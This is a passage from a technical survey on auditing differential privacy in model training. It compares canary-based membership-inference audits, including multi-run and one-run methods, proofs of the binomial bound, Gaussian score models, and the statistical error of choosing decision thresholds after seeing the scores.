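An attacker who sees every update can subtract the weights after each step from the weights before it, which reveals the noisy sum of gradients. Suppose the canary's gradient has the full clipped length c and no other gradient has a component in its direction. The canary then shifts the sum by c in that direction, where the noise has standard deviation σc, so μ = 1/σ for one step. If each step uses the whole dataset, T steps together give μ = √T/σ.

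Suppose the attacker sees only the starting and final weights. If the canary pushes the weights in the same direction at every step and nothing else in training reacts to it, the total change in the weights contains a signal of Tc and noise with standard deviation √T·σc. The ratio is again √T/σ, so in this idealized case hiding the intermediate updates does not weaken the attack.

In real training, earlier steps affect later ones. Near the bottom of a bowl-shaped loss, each step pulls the weights partway back towards the optimum, which shrinks the traces of earlier steps. If a fraction λ of any displacement survives each step, μ for the final weights levels off at (1/σ)·√((1 + λ)/(1 − λ)). With σ = 10, λ = 0.9 and 100 steps, μ is 1 for an attacker who sees every update and 0.44 for one who sees only the final weights. This calculation doesn't carry over to neural networks, because their losses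 are not simple bowls. But a real canary's gradient changes direction as the weights move and shrinks as the model learns the canary, so the final weights usually show a weaker signal than the full sequence of updates.

Query access can hide still more, since the loss on one record reduces all the weights to a single number. But the attacker can query a record other than the canary. In *Adversarial Sample-Based Approach for Tighter Privacy Auditing in Final Model-Only Scenarios*, Yoon, Jeung and No (2024) plant a blank image but measure the loss on a different image, which they have altered to separate models trained with the canary from models trained without it. This is valid because the privacy guarantee covers every computation on the final model. They optimize the altered image on one set of models and measure the bound on another.

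Restricting a model's answers may also protect less than it seems to. HAMP, a defence without a differential privacy guarantee, disguises a model's confidence scores but keeps the predicted label. Modi and colleagues reproduced an attack on it that uses only labels. The attacker submits 18 flipped and shifted versions of a mislabelled image and checks which ones the model still gives the wrong label from training. The attack identified 28.5% of members at an FPR of 0.1%.

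### The experiments

The table gives the bounds as first published. Several of these audits used the same models to choose the threshold and to compute the bound, which can inflate the bound.

| Audit | Canary | Attacker sees | Models per audit | Data and claimed ε | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jagielski and colleagues, 2020 | ClipBKD | Final model | 1,000, plus 1,000 to set the threshold | Purchase-100, 4 | 0.46 |
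| Nasr and colleagues, 2021 | Natural record | Answers to queries | 1,000 trials | CIFAR-10, 4 | 0.31 |
| Nasr and colleagues, 2021 | Gradients and whole dataset | Every update | 1,000 trials in most attacks | MNIST, 2 | Close to 2 |
| Nasr and colleagues, 2023 | Gradient | Every update | 2 | Several natural datasets | Close to the claim |
| Annamalai and De Cristofaro, 2024 | Blank image, crafted starting weights | Final model | 200 | MNIST, 10 | 6.48 |
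| Annamalai and De Cristofaro, 2024 | Blank image, crafted starting weights | Final model | 200 | CIFAR-10, 10 | 4.96 |
| Yoon and colleagues, 2024 | Blank image, altered query | Final model | 1,024 | MNIST, 10 | 4.91 |

Jagielski and colleagues asked whether DP-SGD protects people better than its proof guarantees. On Purchase-100, an ordinary membership attack gave a lower bound on ε of only 0.04, and ClipBKD raised it more than tenfold. Theorists had already reduced the proven ε by factors of more than 1,000 through better analysis. Most of the new lower bounds were within a factor of about 12 of the proven ε, so Jagielski and colleagues concluded that no similar reduction was possible.

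They also found that random starting weights can make a canary harder to detect. They trained networks on Fashion-MNIST without noise and with a clipping length of 1. When every run started from the same weights, the attack was perfect and the bound reached its maximum of 4.54. The bound fell to 0.42 with the usual random start and to 0.09 with twice the usual randomness, though the models were equally accurate in all three cases. For an attacker who learned the starting weights, the bound would return to 4.54, so auditors now commonly use the same starting weights in every run.

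The 2021 audit by Nasr and colleagues tested six attackers of increasing strength. The weakest saw only the loss on a natural record. On CIFAR-10 its TPR was 1.7% and its FPR 0.2%, a ratio of 8.5, suggesting an ε of about 2.1. But with only 17 true positives and 2 false positives, each from 1,000 trials, the uncertainty was so large that the lower bound on ε was only 0.31. On MNIST this attacker did hardly better than chance, perhaps because the digits are so alike.

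The next attacker trained shadow models, which imitate the target model, and altered an image to maximize the shadow models' loss on it. This raised the bounds on all datasets. Later attackers saw the intermediate models, changed the canary during training, inserted gradients and finally chose the whole dataset. Only the last attacker's bound matched the proven ε, so no analysis of DP-SGD can prove a smaller ε without assuming a weaker attacker.

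This left open whether the proof was tight only for unrealistic datasets. In their 2023 audit, Nasr and colleagues kept the natural training data and inserted only a gradient canary, and their lower bounds still came close to the proven ε. They needed only two training runs because each training step gave them a separate observation. They estimated the privacy of individual steps, then calculated how much many steps reveal together.

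However, the calculation magnifies any error in the estimate for one step, and the auditor has to modify the training program. Annamalai and colleagues warn that such audits can miss a large class of bugs. They reserve the term "end-to-end" for audits that leave the program unchanged and examine only its final output.

Audits that used only the final model gave bounds far below the proven ε. According to Annamalai and De Cristofaro, at a claimed ε of 8, De and colleagues reached only about 2 on MNIST, and Nasr and colleagues about 1.6 on CIFAR-10. Annamalai and De Cristofaro closed much of the gap by choosing the starting weights. The privacy guarantee holds for any starting weights, so they trained a model without privacy on similar data and started every private run from its weights. Because this model already fitted ordinary records, their gradients were small, while the blank image still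 produced a large one. On MNIST, five rounds of this pre-training halved the average gradient length and raised the bound from 3.41 to 6.48. On CIFAR-10, the chosen starting weights raised it from 0.69 to 4.96.

This scenario could arise in practice, because developers often download a public model and fine-tune it privately, and an attacker might have published the starting weights. When Annamalai and De Cristofaro fine-tuned only the last layer of a pre-trained image classifier, their bounds came even closer to the claimed ε of 10, but they report 8.30 in the introduction and 9.33 in the results section. They averaged their bounds over five repetitions. At a claimed ε of 1, the averages for full training were at most 0.08, and 200 models are too few to measure such small values well.

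Also in 2024, Cebere, Bellet and Papernot combined a gradient canary with access to the final weights alone. According to Modi and colleagues, the auditor finds the single weight that moves most in a trial run, makes the canary push only on that weight, and measures how far it has moved by the end of training. Modi and colleagues call these audits nearly tight, meaning that the bounds are within about 30% of the proven limit, but Annamalai and colleagues class them as not tight. Annamalai and De Cristofaro report a significant gap when the program samples its batches at random. They avoided this problem in their own audit by using the whole dataset at every step.

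Yoon and colleagues used neither crafted gradients nor crafted starting weights. At a claimed ε of 10, their altered query image raised the average bound on MNIST from 4.39 to 4.91, a real but modest gain given ten repetitions and a standard deviation under 0.3. At a claimed ε of 1, the bound rose from 0.21 to 0.23, which is well within the noise.

### Real protection or weak attacks

The low bounds for final models may mean that hiding the intermediate updates protects people, or that auditors have not yet found the best attack. The answer matters because developers often accept a large claimed ε in the hope that the true leakage is much smaller. Nasr and colleagues noted in 2021 that researchers had even trained models at ε = 100,000, relying on such evidence.

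For certain well-behaved losses, later training steps provably hide the influence of earlier ones, which gives real protection. Nobody has extended this result to neural networks in general, and one obstacle is a loss function that Annamalai constructed in 2024. With that loss, the final weights encode everything from the earlier steps, so hiding those steps gives no protection. Yoon and colleagues reply that such a loss is a special case and leaves the question open for ordinary networks.

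The experiments give some support to both explanations. In 2021 Nasr and colleagues found that their attacker did almost as well with only the final model as with all the intermediate ones. This suggests that many earlier bounds were low more because of the choice of canary than because the updates were hidden. The crafted starting weights then raised the bound on CIFAR-10 sevenfold without giving the attacker any more access to the training process, so hiding the updates does not always bring ε down to about 1. But a network with ordinary starting weights may leak much less, and its true ε could still be close to 0.69.

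Modi and colleagues added to the dispute in 2026 with a filter that removes outliers during training. After each pass through MNIST or CIFAR-10, the filter drops the five records in each class with the largest gradients. The size of a record's gradient depends only on that record and the privately trained model, so two neighbouring datasets remain neighbours after filtering, and the proven ε stays the same. But the audit bounds fell sharply, with ClipBKD's dropping from 3.46 on MNIST and 2.93 on CIFAR-10 to zero. Accuracy fell by at most 1.5 percentage points in all but one setting of their main comparison.

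They also tried to design a canary that would escape the filter. The best attempt survived for about 17 of the 100 passes on average, compared with about 6 when they optimized the canary without penalizing it for being caught. But the optimized canary was harder for the audit to detect. Without the filter, its bound was 1.96, against 2.45 for the image they started from.

Modi and colleagues conclude that either the filtered algorithm leaks less or current audits miss some of the leakage. The canary itself probably is protected, since a record that the program drops early has little time to influence the model. The zero result is much weaker evidence that the roughly 90% of records that stay are protected. Modi and colleagues checked those too and found none as exposed as the canary had been without the filter, but that check also depends on the strength of the attack.

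### How much an attacker must know about the population

Attacks may also be weak because the attacker knows too little about the population the training data came from. Most attackers learn about it from reference samples, which are fresh records from that population. Haghifam, Smith and Ullman (2025), in *The Sample Complexity of Membership Inference and Privacy Auditing*, asked how many reference samples an attacker needs.

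Haghifam and colleagues studied a simple algorithm that publishes the average of n records plus noise. Each record is a list of d numbers from a Gaussian population, and the noise is ρ times as large as the natural variation between records. An attacker who knows the population perfectly can detect members once d reaches roughly n + n²ρ². The researchers proved that an attacker who must learn about the population from reference samples needs at least about n + n²ρ² of them to do even slightly better than guessing, however large d is.

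For n = 1,000 and ρ = 0.5, the formula gives 251,000 reference samples, ignoring constant factors, or about 250 times the number of records the algorithm used. The attacker needs these samples to learn how the d numbers vary together. An attacker who already knows this needs only about 1/ρ² samples, or four in this example.

Current attacks cannot exploit so much data. They typically train shadow models on reference samples to set a threshold, but the formula that scores a record doesn't depend on the population. Beyond roughly n samples, more data barely improves the attacks. Haghifam and colleagues therefore suspect that existing audits underestimate leakage. Their theorem concerns averages, and nobody has shown that the same gap exists for neural networks. The theorem doesn't invalidate any lower bound, because an auditor who trains models with and without a canary measures the error rates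 directly. A poor scoring formula can only make the resulting bound too low.

### The cost

Nasr and colleagues used 3,000 GPU-hours for their 2021 experiments with natural records. Annamalai and De Cristofaro, who used shallow networks, report that auditing one model took about 16 GPU-hours on MNIST and 50 on CIFAR-10. Yoon and colleagues trained 1,024 models in each of ten repetitions, or over 10,000 models for every claimed ε. In 2026, an audit by Modi and colleagues ran on 5 to 20 NVIDIA H200 processors for 5 to 30 hours.

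All of these networks are tiny by industrial standards. In *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (2023), Berrada, De and colleagues privately fine-tuned a 947-million-parameter image classifier at ε = 8. Few developers could train a model of this size even the hundreds of times that the Gaussian route needs, let alone the 11,000 times per side that the direct formulas need to certify a bound of 8. The two-run audit is feasible, but it requires access to every update, so it cannot measure what the final model alone reveals.

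## Auditing with a single training run

A one-run audit plants thousands of canaries in a single model instead of training thousands of models to test one canary, as a multi-run audit does. It therefore needs only one training run, which the developer may have planned anyway. Auditors had tested many canaries in one model before 2023, but they assumed that the guesses were independent, which isn't true of guesses about the same model. Steinke and colleagues gave a proof that doesn't need this assumption.

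### The procedure

1. The auditor prepares m canaries and tosses a fair coin for each. Heads puts the canary in the training set and tails leaves it out. All other training records stay in.
2. The auditor trains one model.
3. An attacker who knows the canaries but not the coins gives each canary a score, which should be higher for canaries that were in the training set.
4. The attacker guesses "in" for the highest scores and "out" for the lowest, and abstains on the rest. The auditor has to fix the number of guesses, r, before seeing the scores.
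5. The auditor counts the correct guesses, v, and converts the count into a lower bound on ε.

The score depends on what the attacker can see. With white-box access, the attacker measures how far the weights moved at each step in the direction the canary would have pushed them, and adds up these distances. With black-box access, the score is the drop in the model's loss on the canary between the start and the end of training.

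Tossing an independent coin for each canary makes the size of the training set random. An auditor who needs a fixed size can prepare m pairs of canaries and toss a coin to decide which one of each pair to include. The attacker then guesses which one was included, and the bound applies to swapping a record instead of adding or removing one. The auditor can also toss a coin for each user to decide whether to include all of that user's data or none of it.

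### The theorem and its proof

Write p = e^ε/(e^ε + 1) for the highest accuracy that ε-differential privacy allows on one fair coin. With δ = 0, Steinke and colleagues proved that for every v,

Pr[at least v of the r guesses are correct] ≤ Pr[Binomial(r, p) ≥ v].

The attacker can therefore do no better than someone whose guesses are each independently correct with probability p. An algorithm that applies randomized response to each coin reaches this limit exactly, so no stronger bound can hold for all ε-private algorithms.

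Such a theorem isn't obviously possible, because ε limits the effect of one canary and here all m coins vary at once. For two training sets that differ in 1,000 canaries, the definition gives a bound of 1,000ε, which is too loose to be useful. The proof avoids this problem by considering the coins one at a time.

Fix the attacker's complete list of guesses, t, and suppose that someone has revealed the first i − 1 coins. Write S_i for coin i and h for the revealed coins. Since coin i is fair and independent of the others, Bayes' rule gives

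Pr[S_i = in | t, h] = 1 / (1 + Pr[t | S_i = out, h] / Pr[t | S_i = in, h]).

Both probabilities in the ratio are averages over the coins that are still hidden. For any setting of those coins, the two training sets differ only in canary i, so the probabilities of t differ by a factor of at most e^ε. The averages therefore differ by at most the same factor, which puts the ratio between e^−ε and e^ε and the probability that coin i was "in" between 1 − p and p. Whichever way the attacker guessed, the guess is right with probability at most p, no matter how the earlier coins fell.

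The last step is to bound the total number of correct guesses. We can simulate the guesses in order by drawing a random number between 0 and 1 for each. A guess counts as correct if its number is below the guess's probability of being right, given the coins already revealed. This reproduces the true distribution of correct guesses. That probability is never above p, so every correct guess has a number below p. The number of correct guesses therefore can't exceed the number of draws below p, which follows the Binomial(r, p) distribution. This holds for every t, so it also holds on average over t.

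The argument makes no assumption about how the scores relate to each other. They may be correlated because two canaries are similar or because the model fits a group of them together, but t already reflects any such correlation, and the proof holds t fixed. Only the coins, which the auditor controls, have to be independent.

### From correct guesses to a bound

To get a bound at 95% confidence, the auditor computes the probability of v or more correct guesses for each ε. This probability grows with ε, and the bound is the largest ε for which it is below 5%.

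Suppose the attacker makes 100 guesses and all of them are correct. The probability of this is p^100, which equals 5% when p = 0.9705. The bound is therefore

ln(0.9705 / 0.0295) ≈ 3.49.

No set of 100 guesses can certify more than that, even if the algorithm outputs its training data. A set of r guesses with no errors certifies a bound of about ln(r/3), so a bound of 8 requires roughly 8,900 correct guesses. The multi-run audit needed about 11,000 models on each side for the same bound. The single-run audit needs only one model, but that model must contain a detectable trace of thousands of separate canaries.

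Less accurate attacks lose more to sampling error. Steinke and colleagues calculate that 75 correct guesses out of 100 support a lower bound on ε of only 0.70, although 75% accuracy corresponds to an ε of ln 3, or 1.10. The loss is small with 10,000 guesses. An attacker with 98.2% accuracy, the most that ε = 4 allows, then gets a bound of 3.87.

### What δ costs

When δ is above zero, the limit p can fail for some outputs, and the theorem needs an extra term. With B for a Binomial(r, p) variable,

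Pr[at least v correct] ≤ Pr[B ≥ v] + 2mδ · α, where α = max over i of Pr[v − i ≤ B < v] / i.

The limit fails for at most 2mδ coins on average. The theorem allows for the worst distribution of these failures, in which many fall in the same run and each gives the attacker a free correct guess. Given that average, a run with i free guesses has probability at most 2mδ/i. In such a run the attacker needs only v − i correct guesses from the remaining evidence. The δ term contains m rather than r, so canaries on which the attacker abstains still count.

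Steinke and colleagues illustrate the drawback with an idealized algorithm that publishes, for each canary, +1 if it was included and −1 if it was not, plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 2. It is μ-GDP with μ = 1, so its true ε is 4.38 at δ = 10^−5. With 100,000 canaries, the best audit guesses whether the canaries with the 1,510 most extreme numbers were included, and gets 1,439 right.

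An accuracy of 95.3% corresponds to an ε of 3.01. Allowing for sampling error lowers this to 2.81, which would be the bound if δ were zero. But 2mδ is 2 here, so the bound must also hold for an algorithm that lets the attacker get about 36 extra guesses right in 5.6% of its runs, which lowers it to 2.675. At that ε, the binomial part accounts for about 0.2 of the permitted 5 percentage points of error, and the δ term accounts for the rest.

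The same algorithm shows why the number of guesses matters. The table uses the expected number of correct guesses for each choice of r.

| Guesses out of 100,000 canaries | Accuracy | Bound if δ were 0 | Bound at δ = 10^−5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 97.5% | 2.91 | 1.56 |
| 1,510 | 95.3% | 2.81 | 2.675 |
| 100,000 | 69.1% | 0.80 | 0.80 |

An attacker who never abstains dilutes the strong evidence with tens of thousands of near-random guesses. Guessing on only 200 canaries makes the attacker more accurate, but a few dozen free guesses could then explain much of the success.

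### Why the bound is loose for Gaussian noise

Even the best choice of r leaves the bound far below 4.38, mostly for reasons other than δ. In this example, a published number x multiplies the odds that the canary was included by e^(x/2). Odds of e^4.38 in either direction therefore require an x above 8.76 or below −8.76, and only about five of the 100,000 canaries are expected to have one. Even if δ did not lower the bound, five correct guesses out of five would certify an ε of only about 0.2 at 95% confidence, so the audit must also include hundreds of canaries with weaker evidence. The theorem's benchmark is randomized response, which gives equally strong evidence about every canary.

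The δ term adds to the problem because the theorem also has to cover algorithms that concentrate their failures in a few runs. Steinke and colleagues construct one that reveals extra coins in only 5% of its runs. In those runs, accuracy rises by roughly δ multiplied by m/(0.05r), or about 1,300 times δ in the example above. They consider such behaviour pathological and don't expect it from real training, but they know of no general way to rule it out.

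Steinke and colleagues also tested the method on an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 with 5,000 canaries. Each was a Dirac canary, a gradient that is zero except at one randomly chosen weight, and no two canaries used the same weight. The attacker had white-box access. For claimed guarantees of ε = 1, 2, 4 and 8, the audit's lower bounds were 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5. These figures are somewhat too high because they tried several numbers of guesses and kept the best result. At ε = 8, planting the canaries reduced the classifier's accuracy from 78% to 76%.

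### Using the whole trade-off curve

A pure ε guarantee sets the same limit on accuracy whether the attacker guesses on every canary or only on the most extreme 1.5%. For Gaussian noise with μ = 1, the best possible accuracy is 69% in the first case and 95% in the second. An audit that accounts for this difference can draw a stronger conclusion from the same guesses.

In *Auditing f-Differential Privacy in One Run*, Mahloujifar, Melis and Chaudhuri (2025) test a complete trade-off curve, f, instead of one pair of ε and δ. They first work out how often an attacker can be right about a single canary if f holds. Since guesses about different canaries may succeed or fail together, they then bound the probability of exactly i correct guesses using the probabilities of smaller counts.

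The derivation of this relation has two cases. If the first guess is right, the curve f limits the probability directly. If it is wrong, applying f again would make the bound too loose, so the derivation relies on symmetry, since shuffling the canaries doesn't change the distribution of the number of correct guesses. A program applies the relation step by step and rejects f if the observed count would be too unlikely under it.

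The auditor still has to choose which curves to test, usually the Gaussian family. The audit then finds the smallest μ that the guesses don't rule out and converts it to an ε. As in multi-run audits, this conversion is valid only if the true curve has the assumed shape. Mahloujifar and colleagues acknowledge that this may be impossible to prove for an attacker who sees only the final model.

Dorseuil and colleagues repeated both white-box audits on CIFAR-10 at a claimed ε of 8, this time without choosing the number of guesses after the fact. The average bound rose from about 3.1 with the original theorem to 4.4 with the trade-off curve.

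Mahloujifar and colleagues also describe a version with more than two possible answers. The auditor prepares k alternative records for each position in the training set and includes one at random, and the attacker guesses which. A blind guess is right with probability 1/k, so each correct answer is stronger evidence and the audit can use fewer canaries.

*Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (Xiang, Wang and Wang, 2025) treats the coins as a message of m bits, training as a noisy channel, and the attacker as a receiver who tries to decode the message from the model. Information theory limits how much of the message can reach the attacker. Steinke and colleagues had already proved one such limit: with δ = 0, the model carries at most ε²/8 units of information per canary, measured with natural logarithms. At ε = 1 this is about 0.18 bits, out of the one bit in each coin. Xiang and colleagues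 use the channel model to ask when one run can be enough.

A follow-up, *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (2025), combines the trade-off curve with order statistics, which describe how the highest score, the second highest and so on are distributed. The attacker uses them to pick out the most reliable guesses. According to the paper, the auditor then no longer has to balance the number of guesses against their accuracy.

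### What one run cannot reveal

Better statistics can't remove every gap between the bound and the true ε. The proof of the binomial limit treats each guess as if the attacker already knew the earlier coin flips, but a real attacker has to guess without knowing any of them. Some algorithms leak only to an attacker who knows those earlier flips.

A program that prints whether the number of included canaries is odd or even has no finite ε, because adding one canary always changes the answer. A multi-run audit with a single canary would detect this perfectly. In a one-run audit with 5,000 canaries, the printed answer doesn't help the attacker guess whether any individual canary was included, so the guesses are right half the time.

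A single run also samples the algorithm's randomness only once. If a faulty program published its training set in 1% of its runs, 99 out of 100 one-run audits would find nothing. A multi-run audit with 1,000 models per side would catch the leak about ten times, which is enough for a positive bound. Steinke and colleagues suggest a compromise of several runs with many canaries each, which would reduce this risk with a moderate amount of computation.

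*How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett, 2025) studies the limits of audits that rely on guesses and assume nothing about the algorithm. It identifies the main obstacle as interference between canaries, where the effect of one canary on the model can hide the effect of another. The odd-or-even program is the extreme case. Interference can make a bound much too low, though the bound remains valid. Adding canaries may increase both the amount of evidence and the interference.

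Dirac canaries largely avoid the problem because each one affects its own weight. This is one reason white-box audits do much better than black-box ones.

### Modelling the scores directly

Turning each score into "in", "out" or an abstention discards information, so Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Ask Gauss*, work with the scores directly. Their audit also uses Dirac canaries and white-box access. At each of the T training steps, the auditor reads the noisy gradient at the canary's weight. The score is the sum of these readings divided by √T.

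If the canary was absent, the readings contain only noise, and the score follows a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σc, where c is the clipping length. If it was present, it entered each batch with probability q and added c to the reading whenever it did. By the central limit theorem, the score is then approximately Gaussian with

mean = √T · q · c and variance = σ²c² + q(1 − q)c².

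In the main experiment on CIFAR-10, T was 2,500, q was 0.082, σ was 2.62 and c was 1. The scores should therefore be centred at about 4.1 for the included canaries and 0 for the others, with a standard deviation of about 2.6 in both groups. The centres are about 1.56 standard deviations apart.

The auditor estimates both means and both standard deviations from the scores of 5,000 canaries and builds a 95% confidence region around the four estimates. Each point in the region describes a pair of Gaussians, and each pair has an exact ε at the chosen δ. The smallest ε in the region is the audit bound.

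This method uses every score, including the thousands in the middle on which a guessing attacker would abstain. With about 2,500 scores in each group, the auditor can estimate the distance between the groups' centres with a standard error of about 0.03 standard deviations. The auditor then uses the Gaussian formula to calculate the far tails.

Agrawal and colleagues compared the three methods on a correct program with a claimed ε of 8 and on three versions in which they had planted errors.

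| Program | True ε | Steinke and colleagues | Mahloujifar and colleagues | Agrawal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8.00 | 3.33 | 4.70 | 6.65 |
| Noise set for half the actual clipping length | 21.98 | 5.54 | 9.40 | 15.84 |
| Twice as many steps as planned | 12.12 | 4.32 | 6.65 | 9.78 |
| Twice the planned sampling rate | 18.88 | 5.53 | 9.37 | 16.16 |

An audit detects an error when its bound exceeds the claimed 8. The Gaussian score model detected all three errors, the trade-off curve detected two, and the original method detected none. With only 100 canaries, the Gaussian model's bound was higher than the other methods' bounds with nearly 2,500. Its advantage shrank with smaller batches, in which each canary appears less often. At a batch size of 1,024 instead of 4,096, its bound on the correct program was 4.5, compared with 3.2 for the trade-off curve.

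### The assumptions behind the higher bound

The increase from 4.70 to 6.65 depends on assumptions that the binomial theorem doesn't make.

The model assumes that the gradients of ordinary records contribute nothing at the canaries' weights. Agrawal and colleagues tested this by comparing the scores of absent canaries with the predicted noise, and found a close match except in the extreme tails, where they had few scores. But ε at δ = 10^−5 depends on those tails, and a few thousand scores are too few to confirm probabilities that small.

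The model also assumes that the canary's gradient has the full clipped length at every step. A Dirac canary meets this condition by design, but a photograph or a passage of text generally doesn't, because its gradient shrinks as the network learns it.

Given these two conditions, the Gaussian approximation is a minor concern, since Agrawal and colleagues estimate its error in the relevant tail at about 2 × 10^−8, far below δ. A more serious assumption is that the scores in each group are independent draws from the same distribution. All the scores come from one training run, so they may depend on each other, and the binomial theorem was valuable because it holds whatever that dependence is.

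The 6.65 that Agrawal and colleagues obtained also depends on their confidence region, an elliptical region estimated by repeatedly resampling the scores. The coverage of such a region is guaranteed only as the number of scores grows without limit. They also tried a rectangular region, whose coverage is guaranteed for any number of scores if the Gaussian model holds. It gave lower bounds at every number of canaries they tested.

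The planted errors don't test these assumptions very hard, since all three changed the amount of noise or the number of times a canary took part and left the scores roughly Gaussian. A bug that revealed a few canaries completely and protected the rest would produce scores of a different shape, and the fitted Gaussians could then overestimate or underestimate the leak. The method is well suited to a developer checking DP-SGD code for calibration errors. An auditor who wants to accuse someone else of breaking a guarantee should prefer the binomial bound if it is high enough.

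### The black-box gap

All the one-run bounds above come from white-box attackers, who saw every update and planted artificial gradients. Steinke and colleagues also tried a black-box version in which the canaries were real images, either mislabelled or unchanged, and the attacker used only the model's losses. The black-box bounds were much more sensitive to the setup. In the white-box audits, more canaries gave higher bounds, up to a point. In the black-box audits, too few canaries left too much sampling error, while too many exceeded what the network could memorize. Adding ordinary training data didn't affect the white-box bounds but greatly reduced the black-box ones, which is a serious limitation because a useful model needs plenty of ordinary data.

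Auditors also can't simply reuse strong canaries from multi-run audits, such as the blank image. If an auditor flipped a separate coin to decide whether to include each of 1,000 identical blank images, the attacker might be able to estimate how many were included but couldn't tell which ones. The canaries therefore have to differ, and it is hard to make thousands of different images that are all conspicuous.

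Another difficulty is that some images have a low loss whether or not the model trained on them. In a multi-run audit, the attacker can learn what score a particular image gets from models trained without it. A one-run audit gives only one score per canary, so the attacker may mistake an easy image for a member.

*Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (Liu, Boglioni and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a stronger attack. Quantile regression predicts a chosen percentile of a quantity instead of its average. Here it predicts how high a record's score is likely to be if the record was not in the training data. The attacker can then compare each canary's score with a threshold specific to that canary, without training the audited model again. The conversion from guesses to ε stays the same, so the bound keeps the guarantee of the binomial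 theorem.

Even so, black-box audits remain far behind. In October 2026, Dorseuil and colleagues wrote that one-run audits were not yet tight in the black-box setting, and they compared only white-box audits. An attacker who guesses on all 5,000 canaries and gets about 60% right supports a bound of only 0.36. To support a bound of 2, the attacker would have to be right on more than 88% of the canaries they guess on.

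## Choosing the decision threshold without spoiling the confidence level

The best threshold for a multi-run audit, or the best number of guesses for a one-run audit, is hard to know in advance. Many auditors have therefore tried every value on the scores from the finished audit and reported the highest bound, while still claiming 95% confidence. In October 2026, Dorseuil and colleagues showed that a bound chosen this way does not hold at 95% confidence. They list seven papers that appear to have made this mistake and six that avoided it by choosing the threshold on separate data.

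### Why the best of many bounds is too high

Suppose 20 auditors independently audit the same algorithm, and each has a 5% chance of reporting a bound above the true ε. The chance that at least one of the bounds is too high is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Anyone who publishes only the largest of the 20 therefore has a 64% chance of publishing a false bound, even though every auditor followed a valid procedure.

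A single auditor who tries 20 thresholds has a similar problem. The error rate is below 64%, because all the bounds come from the same scores and neighbouring thresholds classify most models alike. But if a few models trained without the canary happen to score lower than usual, a threshold just above them produces too few false positives, and the auditor is likely to pick it.

Dorseuil and colleagues measured the effect in a simulation. They drew scores from two Gaussians with variance 1 and means that differed by μ. They therefore knew the true μ, and the best possible attack was to compare a score with a threshold. They ran 10,000 audits for each of 12 settings and computed the bounds by the Gaussian route. The table shows how often the highest bound over all thresholds exceeded the true μ. With a valid method, this would happen at most 5% of the time.

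| True μ | 100 scores per side | 1,000 scores per side | 10,000 scores per side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.3% | 8.2% | 13.4% |
| 1 | 2.9% | 9.0% | 16.4% |
| 2 | 1.8% | 8.9% | 19.4% |
| 4 | 0.0% | 3.4% | 15.3% |

With a threshold fixed in advance, in every setting fewer than 0.3% of the bounds were too high. At μ = 2 with 10,000 scores per side, choosing the best threshold afterwards raised the error rate from 0.24% to 19.4%. Training more models makes the overestimates smaller but more frequent. They are probably more frequent because, with more scores, there are more thresholds to choose from. At a nominal 99% confidence, the worst error rate was 3%, three times the permitted rate.

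Dorseuil and colleagues say in their abstract that earlier audits exceeded the theoretical limit up to four times more often than they should have. That figure comes from the simulation. They did not measure the error rate of the real audits, which would have required repeating each one many times. Their warning that a correct program could fail one audit in five assumes a nearly perfect attack. With a weak attack, even an inflated bound will usually stay below the true ε, which is why the mistake went unnoticed for years.

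### Two arguments for skipping the correction

Several auditors knew about the problem. Steinke and colleagues wrote that trying several numbers of guesses reduces the confidence in their results, and that earlier papers commonly did the same. According to Dorseuil and colleagues, the conference version of that paper omits this caveat. Annamalai and De Cristofaro acknowledged that a technically valid bound requires choosing the threshold on a separate set of scores, but they chose theirs on the scores they used to compute the bound.

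Nasr and colleagues say that the threshold should come from separate observations. An auditor who instead takes the highest bound from the same observations selects the threshold with the most favourable error. Nasr and colleagues also argue that if the two groups of scores are exactly Gaussian, every threshold gives the same μ, which suggests that the auditor gains nothing by choosing. But this equality holds only for the exact error rates, not the observed ones. With a true μ of 1 and 1,000 scores per side, the estimate at the midpoint between the groups has a standard error of about 0.06, and the estimates at other thresholds have their own errors.

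For *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model*, Cebere, Bellet and Papernot (2024) trained 5,000 models for each audit. To avoid training more, they chose the threshold on the same scores they used to measure the error rates. They argued that this was fine because differential privacy holds against any classifier. Differential privacy does limit every classifier's true error rates, but an auditor has only the observed rates, and a classifier chosen because it did well on one set of scores will usually do worse on new ones.

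### Five valid methods

The earlier example shows how much each remedy lowers the bound. With 1,000 models per side, 200 true positives and 10 false positives, the direct formula gave a bound of 2.26 at 95% confidence.

**A threshold fixed beforehand** doesn't weaken the bound if the auditor chooses it well. With the direct formulas, the theoretically best threshold can be too extreme to use. Nasr and colleagues calculated that, for a Gaussian mechanism with μ = 1 and δ = 10^−5, only about one in two million models trained without the canary would reach it. With 5,000 observations, the bound at that threshold was zero. The Gaussian route is much less sensitive to the choice of threshold. An auditor who doesn't know the scale of the scores can fix a rank instead, such as the tenth-highest score among the models without the canary, and the usual Clopper–Pearson limits still apply.

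**A holdout set** lets the auditor try any number of thresholds on some of the models and then compute the bound on the rest. Holding out half of the models in the example leaves 500 per side, with 100 true positives and 5 false positives, and the bound falls to 1.97. The threshold also depends on which models are held out, so results vary more between audits.

**The Bonferroni correction** lets the auditor use all the models both to choose the threshold and to compute the bound. The auditor lists m thresholds before seeing the scores and divides the permitted risk of error by m when computing each confidence limit. All m limits then hold simultaneously at the original confidence level, so the auditor can choose any of the thresholds after seeing the scores. In the example, a grid of 20 thresholds lowers the bound to 1.93, and a grid of 100 lowers it to 1.80.

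**The DKW inequality**, named after Dvoretzky, Kiefer and Wolfowitz, covers every possible threshold without a grid. It limits how far the observed distribution of n independent scores can lie from the true one. At every threshold, the auditor adds

√(ln(2/γ) / (2n))

to each observed error rate, where γ is the total permitted risk. For 95% confidence and n = 1,000, this is 4.3 percentage points. That is tolerable for an error rate of 31%, where Clopper–Pearson adds about 3 points. An FPR of 1% becomes 5.3%, however, and the bound in the example falls to 1.09. The inequality therefore suits the Gaussian route, which can use thresholds in the middle of the range.

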